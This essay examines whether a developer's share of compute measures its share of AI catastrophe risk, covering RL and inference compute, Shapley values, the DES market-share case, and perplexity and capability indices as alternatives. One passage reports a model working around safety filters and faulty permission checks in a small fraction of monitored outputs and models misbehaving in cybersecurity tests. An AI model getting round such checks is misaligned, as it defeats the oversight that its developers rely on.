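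RL and inference are also imperfect substitutes. A model with little RL may stop improving long before it has used 100 times as many tokens, and then no amount of inference would match what RL adds. Ord himself finds that RL made much longer chains of thought useful. When Anthropic turned a conventional model into a reasoning model, the gain at a fixed number of tokens was fairly small, but the new model could make good use of chains about 30 times as long. Because RL and inference each make the other more valuable, an exchange rate between them holds only within the measured range.

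A developer might also improve the slope, getting more from the same compute, by keeping attempts short or supplying better tasks. Attempts tend to get longer as RL proceeds, so each round of training uses more compute. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rounds, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many rounds.

Epoch AI estimated that, in early RL, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. By Ord's cubic rule, tripling RL compute helps only as much as a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training compute. When RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, tripling it adds just 2 percent to the total and is worth doing on either estimate. When the two are equal, tripling RL doubles the total, which would still be a good use of compute at Epoch AI's early rate but a poor one at Ord's.

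On both accounts, the value of a FLOP of RL depends on how much RL the developer has already done. Compute share weights every FLOP equally, so it will tend to understate the contribution of a developer whose first small amount of RL brings large gains and, if Ord is right, to overstate the contribution of one whose RL compute far exceeds its pre-training compute.

Ord's findings also suggest that GPT-5 may be less efficient than it appears. If much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from longer answers, part of the tenfold saving in pre-training compute is compute that the developer has moved from training to inference. Training compute share reflects the saving but excludes the added inference compute.

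### Serving a model

A model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Serving 10¹⁵ tokens to users takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Serving the model therefore takes about eleven times as much compute as training it, and a share of training compute includes none of that serving compute. A total of 10¹⁵ tokens is large but not absurd. A hundred million people would reach it in a year if each used about 27,000 tokens a day, and a reasoning model can use that many on a few difficult questions. The 2N rule overstates the compute needed for text that the system has already processed and stored. InfoCity reports that OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for stored text.

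Including inference can reverse the ranking of two developers. Suppose a second company trains a model of the same size on 60 trillion tokens, twice as many as the first, but serves only 10¹⁴ tokens.

| | Training (FLOP) | Inference (FLOP) | Share of training | Share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 20 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 80% |
| Second developer | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 67% | 20% |

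The inference figure depends on how long the company has been serving the model, because a developer trains a model once but runs it every day. The second developer has two-thirds of the combined total on the day of release, but its share falls towards 9 percent if both developers keep serving tokens at a steady rate, even though neither model has changed.

### Should inference count?

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues for looking beyond training compute. Extra inference can make a trained model more capable, as can software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act on its own. Small, efficient models can also now do on ordinary computers what once required a data centre. In each case, capability can rise without any increase in the training compute that counts towards legal thresholds. Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine, but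 notes that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one impose no duties on inference.

The case for counting inference compute in a developer's share is strongest for risks that grow with use, because training compute is the same whether ten copies of a model are running or a million. If Ord is right that most future gains from reasoning will require more tokens per task, shares that omit inference will also reflect less and less of what models can do.

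The data exist, at least inside the companies. Ansari lists twenty ways to govern AI at the inference stage, grouped into monitoring what a system does, verifying the monitoring records, and enforcing limits. He rates how ready each is for use, relying mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology already in commercial use | 15 | Token counts for each request, output filters, caps on usage |
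| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Secure hardware that confirms which model ran |
| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a stated model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy use for each request |

Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously.

Token counts are the most relevant to a compute share. For billing, all four companies already report the number of tokens in each request, and they count reasoning tokens separately from the visible answer. Multiplying a developer's total tokens by twice the model's number of active parameters would give a reasonable estimate of its inference compute. But outsiders would need both numbers, and most leading developers keep the parameter count secret.

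They would also have to trust the companies' records. Ansari tests each mechanism against weak, moderate and powerful adversaries in four roles, such as the company running the model or a customer. Token counting is relevant to six of the twelve combinations, and he rates it adequate in three. He finds no mechanism adequate against a company that runs models and has a state's resources behind it. The ratings leave out models that people download and run on their own machines, where no provider counts the tokens. Monitoring individual requests raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

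Even with better records, it would be unclear whether the share should include inference at all. Most inference serves harmless requests, and a total in FLOP counts a billion recipes the same as an attempt to break into a power grid that uses as much compute. The same 10¹⁵ tokens could be a trillion answers of 1,000 tokens each or a million projects of a billion tokens each, and the projects are much more likely to include something that no model could do on a small budget. The risk of misuse by one determined person depends on how much compute that person can buy for a single task, which is hard to infer from the developer's total sales.

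Inference compute is also unsuitable for rules that apply before a training run begins, because nobody knows how many tokens a model will generate until people start using it.

Inference that a developer uses for its own research belongs in R&D compute, as when a model writes code or runs experiments for its successor. InfoCity reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model trained with substantial help from earlier models. A share based on final training runs leaves this inference out, and one based on the whole fleet mixes it with the compute that serves customers.

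## Does twice the compute mean twice the contribution to risk?

A developer with twice the compute contributes twice the risk only if every FLOP adds the same amount of danger, no matter who uses it or how many they have already used. We would still need that assumption if every developer published its exact compute and everyone agreed on which computation to count.

### The shape of the curve

Take two developers, one with a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP and one with a run of 10²⁶. If risk is proportional to compute, their shares of the risk are 91 and 9 percent. But capability seems to grow much more slowly than compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, whatever amount the developer starts from. If risk rises in step with capability, a developer's contribution depends on the logarithm of its compute, counted from some baseline C₀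 below which a model poses no danger:

$$s_i = \frac{\log_{10}(C_i/C_0)}{\sum_j \log_{10}(C_j/C_0)}$$

If each run's score is the number of tenfold steps it sits above a baseline of 10²⁴ FLOP, the larger run scores 3 and the smaller run scores 2, so their shares are 60 and 40 percent. Doubling the smaller run's compute would raise its score from 2 to 2.3, an increase of only 15 percent.

The result depends heavily on the baseline, and nobody knows where the baseline is. The smaller run gets a third of the risk if the baseline is the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and none if it is SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

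| Assumption about risk | Share of the 10²⁷ run | Share of the 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to compute | 91% | 9% |
| Logarithmic, baseline 10²⁰ | 54% | 46% |
| Logarithmic, baseline 10²⁴ | 60% | 40% |
| Logarithmic, baseline 10²⁵ | 67% | 33% |
| All or nothing, danger begins at 5 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 50% |
| All or nothing, danger begins at 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 0% |

The last two rows assume that a model becomes dangerous when it acquires one particular ability, and that further improvement adds no risk. The smaller run then contributes either as much risk as the larger one or none.

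Real abilities are less clear-cut, but developers assess them in roughly this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of a Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that its model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If a rival's model had reached both thresholds, the two companies might contribute about equally to the risk from known weapons while the rival contributed all of the risk from new ones, so a single compute share couldn't describe both contributions.

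Risk could still be proportional to compute if risk grew much faster than capability. It would have to increase tenfold with each 0.39 units of capability. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the risk from a leading developer would have to grow about 26-fold each year. Risk could grow that fast for a while if it started out tiny, but a risk of 0.1 percent would reach 68 percent after two years and couldn't grow 26-fold again in the third year.

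One practical advantage of proportional shares is that they don't depend on how companies are organised. Suppose the developer with 10²⁷ FLOP split into two companies that each trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶. Their combined proportional share would still be 91 percent, but under the logarithmic rule with a baseline of 10²⁴, it would rise from 60 to 73 percent. This makes proportional shares convenient for dividing a bill, but it isn't evidence that risk is proportional to compute, and two half-sized models may well be less dangerous than one large one.

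### Risks that do not add up

Now suppose that somebody has measured the risks themselves. Alder has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, Birch has a 10 percent chance, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 37\%$$

Stopping Alder would lower the total from 37 to 10 percent, a fall of 27 points. Stopping Birch would lower it to 30 percent, a fall of 7 points. The two falls add up to 34 points, and the other 3 are the chance that both companies cause a catastrophe.

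The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide the whole 37 points. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), it was originally meant for dividing a financial surplus that several producers had created together. Here, the developers are assumed to arrive one at a time, and each developer's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the risk on arrival, averaged over every possible order. Alder adds 30 points if it arrives first and 27 if it arrives second, so its value is 28.5. Birch adds 10 or 7, so its value is 8.5, which brings the total to 37.

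For n developers, the formula is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over every group that excludes developer i, |S| is the number of developers in the group, and v(S) is the risk if only that group existed. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which they say is the only method with several desirable properties. One of these properties is that anyone who contributes nothing to the outcome receives no responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also relies on this property. *Multivariate Markov-Switching models and tail risk interdependence* (2013) similarly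 uses the Shapley value to divide the risk of a whole financial system among its institutions.

But calculating the Shapley value requires far more information than calculating a compute share, including risk estimates that compute records don't contain. For five developers, someone would have to estimate the risk for each of 31 possible combinations, many of which will never exist, such as a world in which only Meta and Anthropic develop AI.

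The estimates are especially hard because stopping one developer changes what the others do. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, believing his choice makes almost no difference. Each is almost blameless when judged individually, though the group is clearly to blame. AI developers could make the same excuse if each believed that a rival would soon build whatever it refused to build.

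Suppose Birch would take over many of Alder's customers and researchers if Alder closed, raising Birch's chance of causing a catastrophe from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose also that Alder's chance would rise from 30 to 32 percent if Birch closed. Stopping Alder would then lower the total risk by 12 percentage points instead of 27.

Racing has the opposite effect, because each company makes the other more dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this could happen. When one company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, others come under pressure to do the same. They all end up spending less on safety than they would like, and none gets much of a lead. Suppose that without a rival, Alder would take more care and have only a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Birch would have only a 5 percent chance. Stopping either company then removes the risk from that company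 and also lowers the risk from the other.

| | Risk with Alder alone | Risk with Birch alone | Risk with both | Fall if Alder stops | Fall if Birch stops | Shapley values (Alder, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 10% | 37% | 27 points | 7 points | 28.5, 8.5 |
| Replacement | 32% | 25% | 37% | 12 points | 5 points | 22, 15 |
| Racing | 15% | 5% | 37% | 32 points | 22 points | 23.5, 13.5 |

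When both companies operate, the total risk is the same in every row, and so is each company's own chance of causing a catastrophe. But Alder's share of the Shapley total is 77 percent if the risks are independent, 59 percent with replacement and 64 percent with racing. Its share of the pair's training compute is 71 percent in every row, which is fairly close to 77 percent only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

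Some evidence suggests that competition affects how much risk people take. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that government officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival country.

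A game is weak evidence about how large companies or governments behave. But if developers that fall behind do take more risks, and also have less compute, their compute share will understate their contribution to risk. The leader's share may also understate its contribution, since its progress adds to the pressure on the others.

Even a correct Shapley value would not settle who deserves blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that it may assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a joint task, which doesn't always match people's intuitions. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore also take into account what it would have cost to avoid the harm. For a single person or company, they multiply the reduction in risk that another choice would have brought, δ, by a factor that shrinks as the extra cost c of that choice rises:

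$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - c}{N}$$

Here N sets how much weight to give cost, and it must be larger than the cost of any available choice. A company that omitted a cheap safeguard that would have cut the risk by 7 points deserves nearly the full 7 points of blame. It deserves much less if the only way to achieve the same cut was to close. For a group, the cost includes the cost of coordinating, so fishermen who share no language are less to blame than fishermen who could easily have agreed on a limit.

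### The same compute with different precautions

Two developers can also use equal compute with very different amounts of care. If q is the risk that a developer creates per FLOP, its share of the risk is

$$\frac{q_i C_i}{\sum_j q_j C_j}$$

even in the most favourable case, in which risk is proportional to compute and the risks simply add. Suppose Alder, with 62.5 percent of the compute, has safeguards that remove four-fifths of its risk, while Birch and Cedar have none. Alder's share of the risk falls to 25 percent, the same as Cedar's, and Birch's rises to 50.

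Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same training compute because they are the same model with identical weights, but Anthropic releases them with different precautions. It makes Fable 5.1 generally available, with extra safeguards that block dangerous tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to people and organisations it has vetted. If Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to everyone instead, its compute share would have been the same.

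Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced an earlier pair built in the same way, warned that criminals could do serious damage with the model's abilities if it had no safeguards. Fable 5's safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, which happens on average in less than 5 percent of sessions. A precaution that affects few users can therefore still greatly reduce the risk, if those few include the dangerous ones.

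The size of the difference is unknown. Anthropic reports finding no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but it has an interest in that conclusion. The safeguards also target misuse, so they protect less against a model that misbehaves on its own. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs.

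A developer's contribution to risk also depends on its security. The two versions have the same weights, so the safeguards that distinguish them must lie outside the weights. A thief who copied the weights would not be bound by those safeguards. A developer that protects its weights poorly can therefore create much more risk than is apparent from its public products. Publishing the weights has a similar effect.

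Estimates of risk can also change while compute stays the same. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It says it became less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

Safety research counts towards R&D compute, so it can raise a developer's compute share while lowering its share of the risk. Suppose two developers pose equal risk, and each spends 100 units of compute on making its models more capable. If one spends another 50 on safety research that halves its own risk, its compute share rises from 50 to 60 percent, while its share of the risk falls from 50 to 33 percent. If it publishes the results and its rival's risk also halves, the total risk falls to half its original level. Each developer then contributes half of that total, although the one that did the safety research still has 60 percent of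 the compute.

Some safety research lowers risk only slightly, and some may raise it. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, which more people will use for more things. But a charge based on R&D compute would make every safety experiment more expensive and would give a developer no reason to add safeguards that take little compute.

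A careful developer could make a negative contribution to the risk. Suppose a reckless company alone would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful one alone would have a 5 percent chance, but the total risk with both is 30 percent because the careful company wins most of the customers. The careful company's Shapley value is then −2.5 percentage points. Outsiders should be sceptical when a company claims to be the careful one, since any company could say so. But measuring contribution by compute share rules out such claims whatever the evidence, because a share can never be negative.

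Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), whom Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047, raise a related objection in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argue that training compute predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how companies distribute a model and how the economy adopts it. Some developers publish their weights, some sell access through an interface they control, and some release nothing. Customers also use similar models in very different ways, and the report stresses that the type of use matters as well as the amount.

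Distribution depends partly on a developer's conduct, since developers choose how to release their models. But adoption also depends on customers, and a developer may not know what they do, especially if it has published the weights. A model that ends up running critical infrastructure can do harm that the same model could not do as a writing aid. Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues would use compute thresholds only as an initial filter, after which a regulator can look into distribution, whereas measuring contribution by compute share leaves out that second step.

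### Carbon emissions and a drug case

In some fields, a share of an input is a good measure of a share of the harm. Carbon dioxide is the clearest example. Global warming is close to proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, at roughly half a degree Celsius per trillion tonnes, so a country that emitted a tenth of the total has caused about a tenth of the warming from carbon dioxide.

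The straight-line relationship between cumulative emissions and warming was not obvious in advance, and scientists established it from measurements and climate models. Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps slightly less heat than the one before, which by itself would produce a logarithmic curve. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller fraction of them and the oceans take up heat less effectively, which roughly cancels that effect. Researchers might in principle find a similar relationship for AI, but there is no record of catastrophes to fit a line to, and the evidence on capability suggests a curve.

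Carbon shares also have limits, because they measure shares of warming, and the damage from warming probably grows faster than temperature. The last half-degree may therefore do more harm than the first. Dividing that damage among countries raises the same problem as dividing risk among AI developers, since the separate contributions don't sum to the total.

The other case comes from American law. From the 1940s until 1971, drug companies sold DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell, whose mother had taken it while pregnant with her, developed a tumour and sued several manufacturers. She could not tell which company had made her mother's pills, because about 200 had sold the drug and many years had passed. Courts normally require a plaintiff to show that a particular defendant caused the injury, so the trial court dismissed her case.

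In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to let Sindell's suit proceed under a new rule. If a plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question. One of the original defendants had already escaped liability by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

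The rule works well because all the manufacturers used the same formula. Suppose a company sold 20 percent of the DES, and 1,000 injured daughters each win $1 million. The company pays $200,000 in every case, whether or not its pills caused the injury, for a total of $200 million. Its pills injured about 200 of the women, so it would have paid about the same total if every plaintiff had been able to identify the right manufacturer.

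Compute is not interchangeable in the way that makes this possible. DES pills were equally dangerous whichever company made them, but one developer can get several times as much capability from a FLOP as another, and safeguards also vary. The court counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage. An equivalent rule for AI would count only the computation that could have led to the catastrophe, which would require knowing how it happened.

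There is also no long series of AI catastrophes over which the errors could average out. After a single catastrophe, a company that had nothing to do with it would pay for somebody else's mistake. Justice Richardson raised a similar objection in his *Sindell* dissent, that a company might have to pay even though it had most likely played no part in the plaintiff's injury. If investigators could tell whose model caused the catastrophe, a court would not need market shares.

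### Is a rough measure better than none?

The best defence of compute shares is that, even though all of this is true, it is unclear what people would use instead. *Sindell* supports this defence to some extent. The majority acknowledged that nobody could work out market shares exactly after so many years, but did not regard this as a serious objection, because juries already divide fault between parties without a precise method.

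Direct estimates of AI risk are not obviously better. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* says they are still highly unreliable and recommends that companies rely mainly on capability tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out that estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters depend on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range. It argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are limited.

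Another alternative is to rely on developers' own claims, but a company has reason to describe its contribution as small. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as an earlier AI policy in New York showed. Compute is easier for outsiders to check, at least for those who run or monitor the data centres. Epoch AI's public estimate that OpenAI has 28 percent of five developers' combined chips may not measure risk correctly, but other people can see how Epoch calculated it and dispute the inputs.

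These are good arguments for publishing compute figures, but weaker ones for using compute shares. Raman and colleagues write about thresholds, which a regulator can set low to leave a margin of safety. Shares allow no such margin, because overstating one developer's contribution means understating another's.

Compute shares can also be less accurate than simply assuming that every developer contributes equally. For the runs of 10²⁷ and 10²⁶ FLOP, compute shares are 91 and 9 percent, while equal shares are 50 percent each. If risk is proportional to compute, equal shares are wrong by 41 points. But if the logarithmic rule with a baseline of 10²⁴ FLOP is right, the true shares are 60 and 40 percent, so equal shares are wrong by 10 points and compute shares by 31. If risk instead grows as a power of compute, compute shares are more accurate than equal shares for these runs only if the exponent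 is above about 0.38.

Suppose one developer has twice its rival's compute, and each developer's contribution to risk is proportional to its compute raised to some exponent. Compute share is then a closer estimate of the larger developer's share of the risk than an equal division only if the exponent is above about 0.49. The choice between the two estimates matters less here than when the gap in compute is wider, because compute share gives the larger developer 67 percent and an equal division gives it 50 percent.

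## What measures could replace or correct a compute share?

A replacement for compute share would have to track capability more closely than compute does while keeping compute's practical advantages. Outsiders should be able to check it, preferably before a developer releases its model. Dividing risk among developers also requires a quantity that can be converted into shares, and several otherwise good measures can't be.

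### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers compare their models by perplexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also suggests that developers promise not to cross certain limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can understand and monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

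Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, L:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

The loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures the loss of the base model, meaning the model after pre-training and before post-training. It uses a fixed snapshot of its own code as the test text and keeps that snapshot out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

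The table gives the values Pachocki discusses in the essay. The middle columns are calculated from the first, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
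| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | New "transformative capabilities" of an unknown kind |

OpenAI's graph is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then falls steeply to GPT-6.2. On the same graph, thezvi sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI systems automating the work.

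Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it already reflects algorithmic efficiency, which would otherwise have to be estimated separately. If a developer finds a better architecture or cleaner data, its model's perplexity falls even though its compute stays the same. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

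But perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, so a risk measure based on perplexity alone would have rated them about equally dangerous.

Even base models with the same loss can have very different abilities. In DeepSeek's tests before post-training, Llama 3.1 405B predicted text slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 but scored almost 13 percentage points lower on competition mathematics. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers make the related point that low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate. A model trained on thousands of retellings of a popular myth will predict another retelling very well, even though the myth is false.

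It is also unclear to what extent lower perplexity caused the new abilities in the table. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but notes that nearly everything about these models improves over time, so any two measures of progress will be correlated. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would therefore have the same weakness as a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, since nobody can say what becomes possible once a model crosses it.

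### Tokenizers, test data and Ord's doubt

Mint's *Explained* notes that perplexity can help compare models when they are tested on the same data with the same tokenization. A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and different developers use different ones. Suppose two models find a 1,000-byte file equally surprising, so that for each of them the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole file is 240. If one tokenizer cuts the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their log-perplexities are

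$$\frac{240}{300} = 0.80 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{240}{250} = 0.96$$

The difference is twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet the models are equally good at predicting the file. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.35 bits per byte.

OpenAI's own series may have the same fault. thezvi mentions a concern that it doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer, o200k, has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, roughly twice as many as the old one. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer and longer tokens, each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's score would have been 0.96 instead of 0.91, and there would have been progress in some of the years after GPT-4 that look flat. The change wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed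 tokenizers again.

This is one way Toby Ord could be right to suspect that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and the choice of test data is another. A developer that adds more code to its training data will predict code better, even if its model improves at nothing else. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, but he used it because it is the measure OpenAI relies on most today. Skill with code is relevant to cyberattacks and to automating AI research, but a model could become much more useful to someone making a pathogen without predicting code any better.

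Loss scores on different texts can't be compared. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.97 on ordinary text is twice GPT-3.5's 0.99 on code, perhaps mainly because code is more repetitive than prose.

### Who has published a score

Microsoft was the first other developer to report a comparable figure. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, gave a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used OpenAI's test data, with permission, and the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this a special case and said other developers might have to report bits per byte and agree on new test data.

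Anthropic has not published an equivalent number. thezvi suggests securities law may be one reason, since the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. Investors might also have asked why a new figure was missing from the prospectus. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects Anthropic had already shown perplexity scores to METR, which evaluates AI models, though he has no inside information.

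Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, interviewed employees about fifteen times and reviewed internal data that included training compute. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. OpenAI acknowledged a similar concern about its perplexity scores but still published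 them.

A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training, months before a release, and can often forecast it from smaller runs. Checking it is harder than checking compute, because a tester needs access to the model and to text that the developer has not trained on. An outside auditor could keep such a text secret. Developers normally want low perplexity, but they would want to report a high figure if rules set a minimum or charged them more as perplexity fell. The auditor would therefore also have to watch for developers raising the figure by leaving text that resembles the test out of the training data.

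### From perplexity to a share

Log-perplexity can't be divided into shares directly, because lower values mean better models and nobody knows how low it can go. Pachocki lists this unknown floor among the weaknesses of his proposal. He expects smaller reductions in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

Converting each loss into effective compute could avoid the first problem. Under the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, ten times the compute removes about a third of the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss. This rule can be applied to OpenAI's 0.76 and Microsoft's 0.819 if we assume it also holds for code.

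| Assumed floor | OpenAI's gap | Microsoft's gap | OpenAI's effective compute relative to Microsoft's | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.819 | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.319 | 3.2 times | 76% |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.169 | 11 times | 92% |

OpenAI's share depends more on the assumed floor than on either measurement. A floor of zero is impossible because no model can predict code perfectly, but the other two floors are consistent with what OpenAI has published. The result also covers only pre-training, and it is a share of effective compute rather than of risk.

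### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, measures finished models, so unlike perplexity it includes the effects of post-training. Epoch AI builds it with the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, which says how sharply scores rise as models improve. The predicted score is

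$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the benchmark's slope is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88 percent. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models link their benchmarks. New benchmarks can also replace old ones that every leading model has mastered.

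The formula uses only the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D). Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would change none of the predicted scores, so the scale has no natural zero. On the 2025 scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Grok 4 scores 2.51. If these numbers are treated as amounts, GPT-5's share of the total is 51 percent. If Epoch AI had set the zero two units higher, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.51, and GPT-5's share would be 56 percent. With the zero 2.5 units higher, its share would be 94 percent. For the same reason, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C.

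A capability index can show which developer is ahead and by how many months of typical progress. Turning that lead into a share requires either converting it into effective compute, as with perplexity, or deciding how risk rises with capability.

The latest rankings also depend on settings and on which models are counted. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, compares leading models in late November 2026 on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads at its highest setting for inference-time compute, but one setting lower it ties with the other leading models at 62.

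An index of public models misses models that a company hasn't released. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that anyone who looked only at public models could still have believed that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

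METR's figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. If the second is right, the ECI slightly favours developers that tune their models to benchmarks, and it makes Anthropic look less capable than it is.

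Outsiders can check a benchmark index better than they can check perplexity, since anyone with access to a released model can rerun the benchmarks. Before release, outsiders depend on the developer for access.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

A general index averages over many skills, most of them harmless. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure the skills that could lead to a catastrophe, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, so they should track risk more closely than any other measure of a model's abilities. Their results can differ from the general index's. Epoch AI also has an ECI for cyber skills alone. On that index, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A general lag of about four months would have understated the leaders' advantage in cyberattacks.

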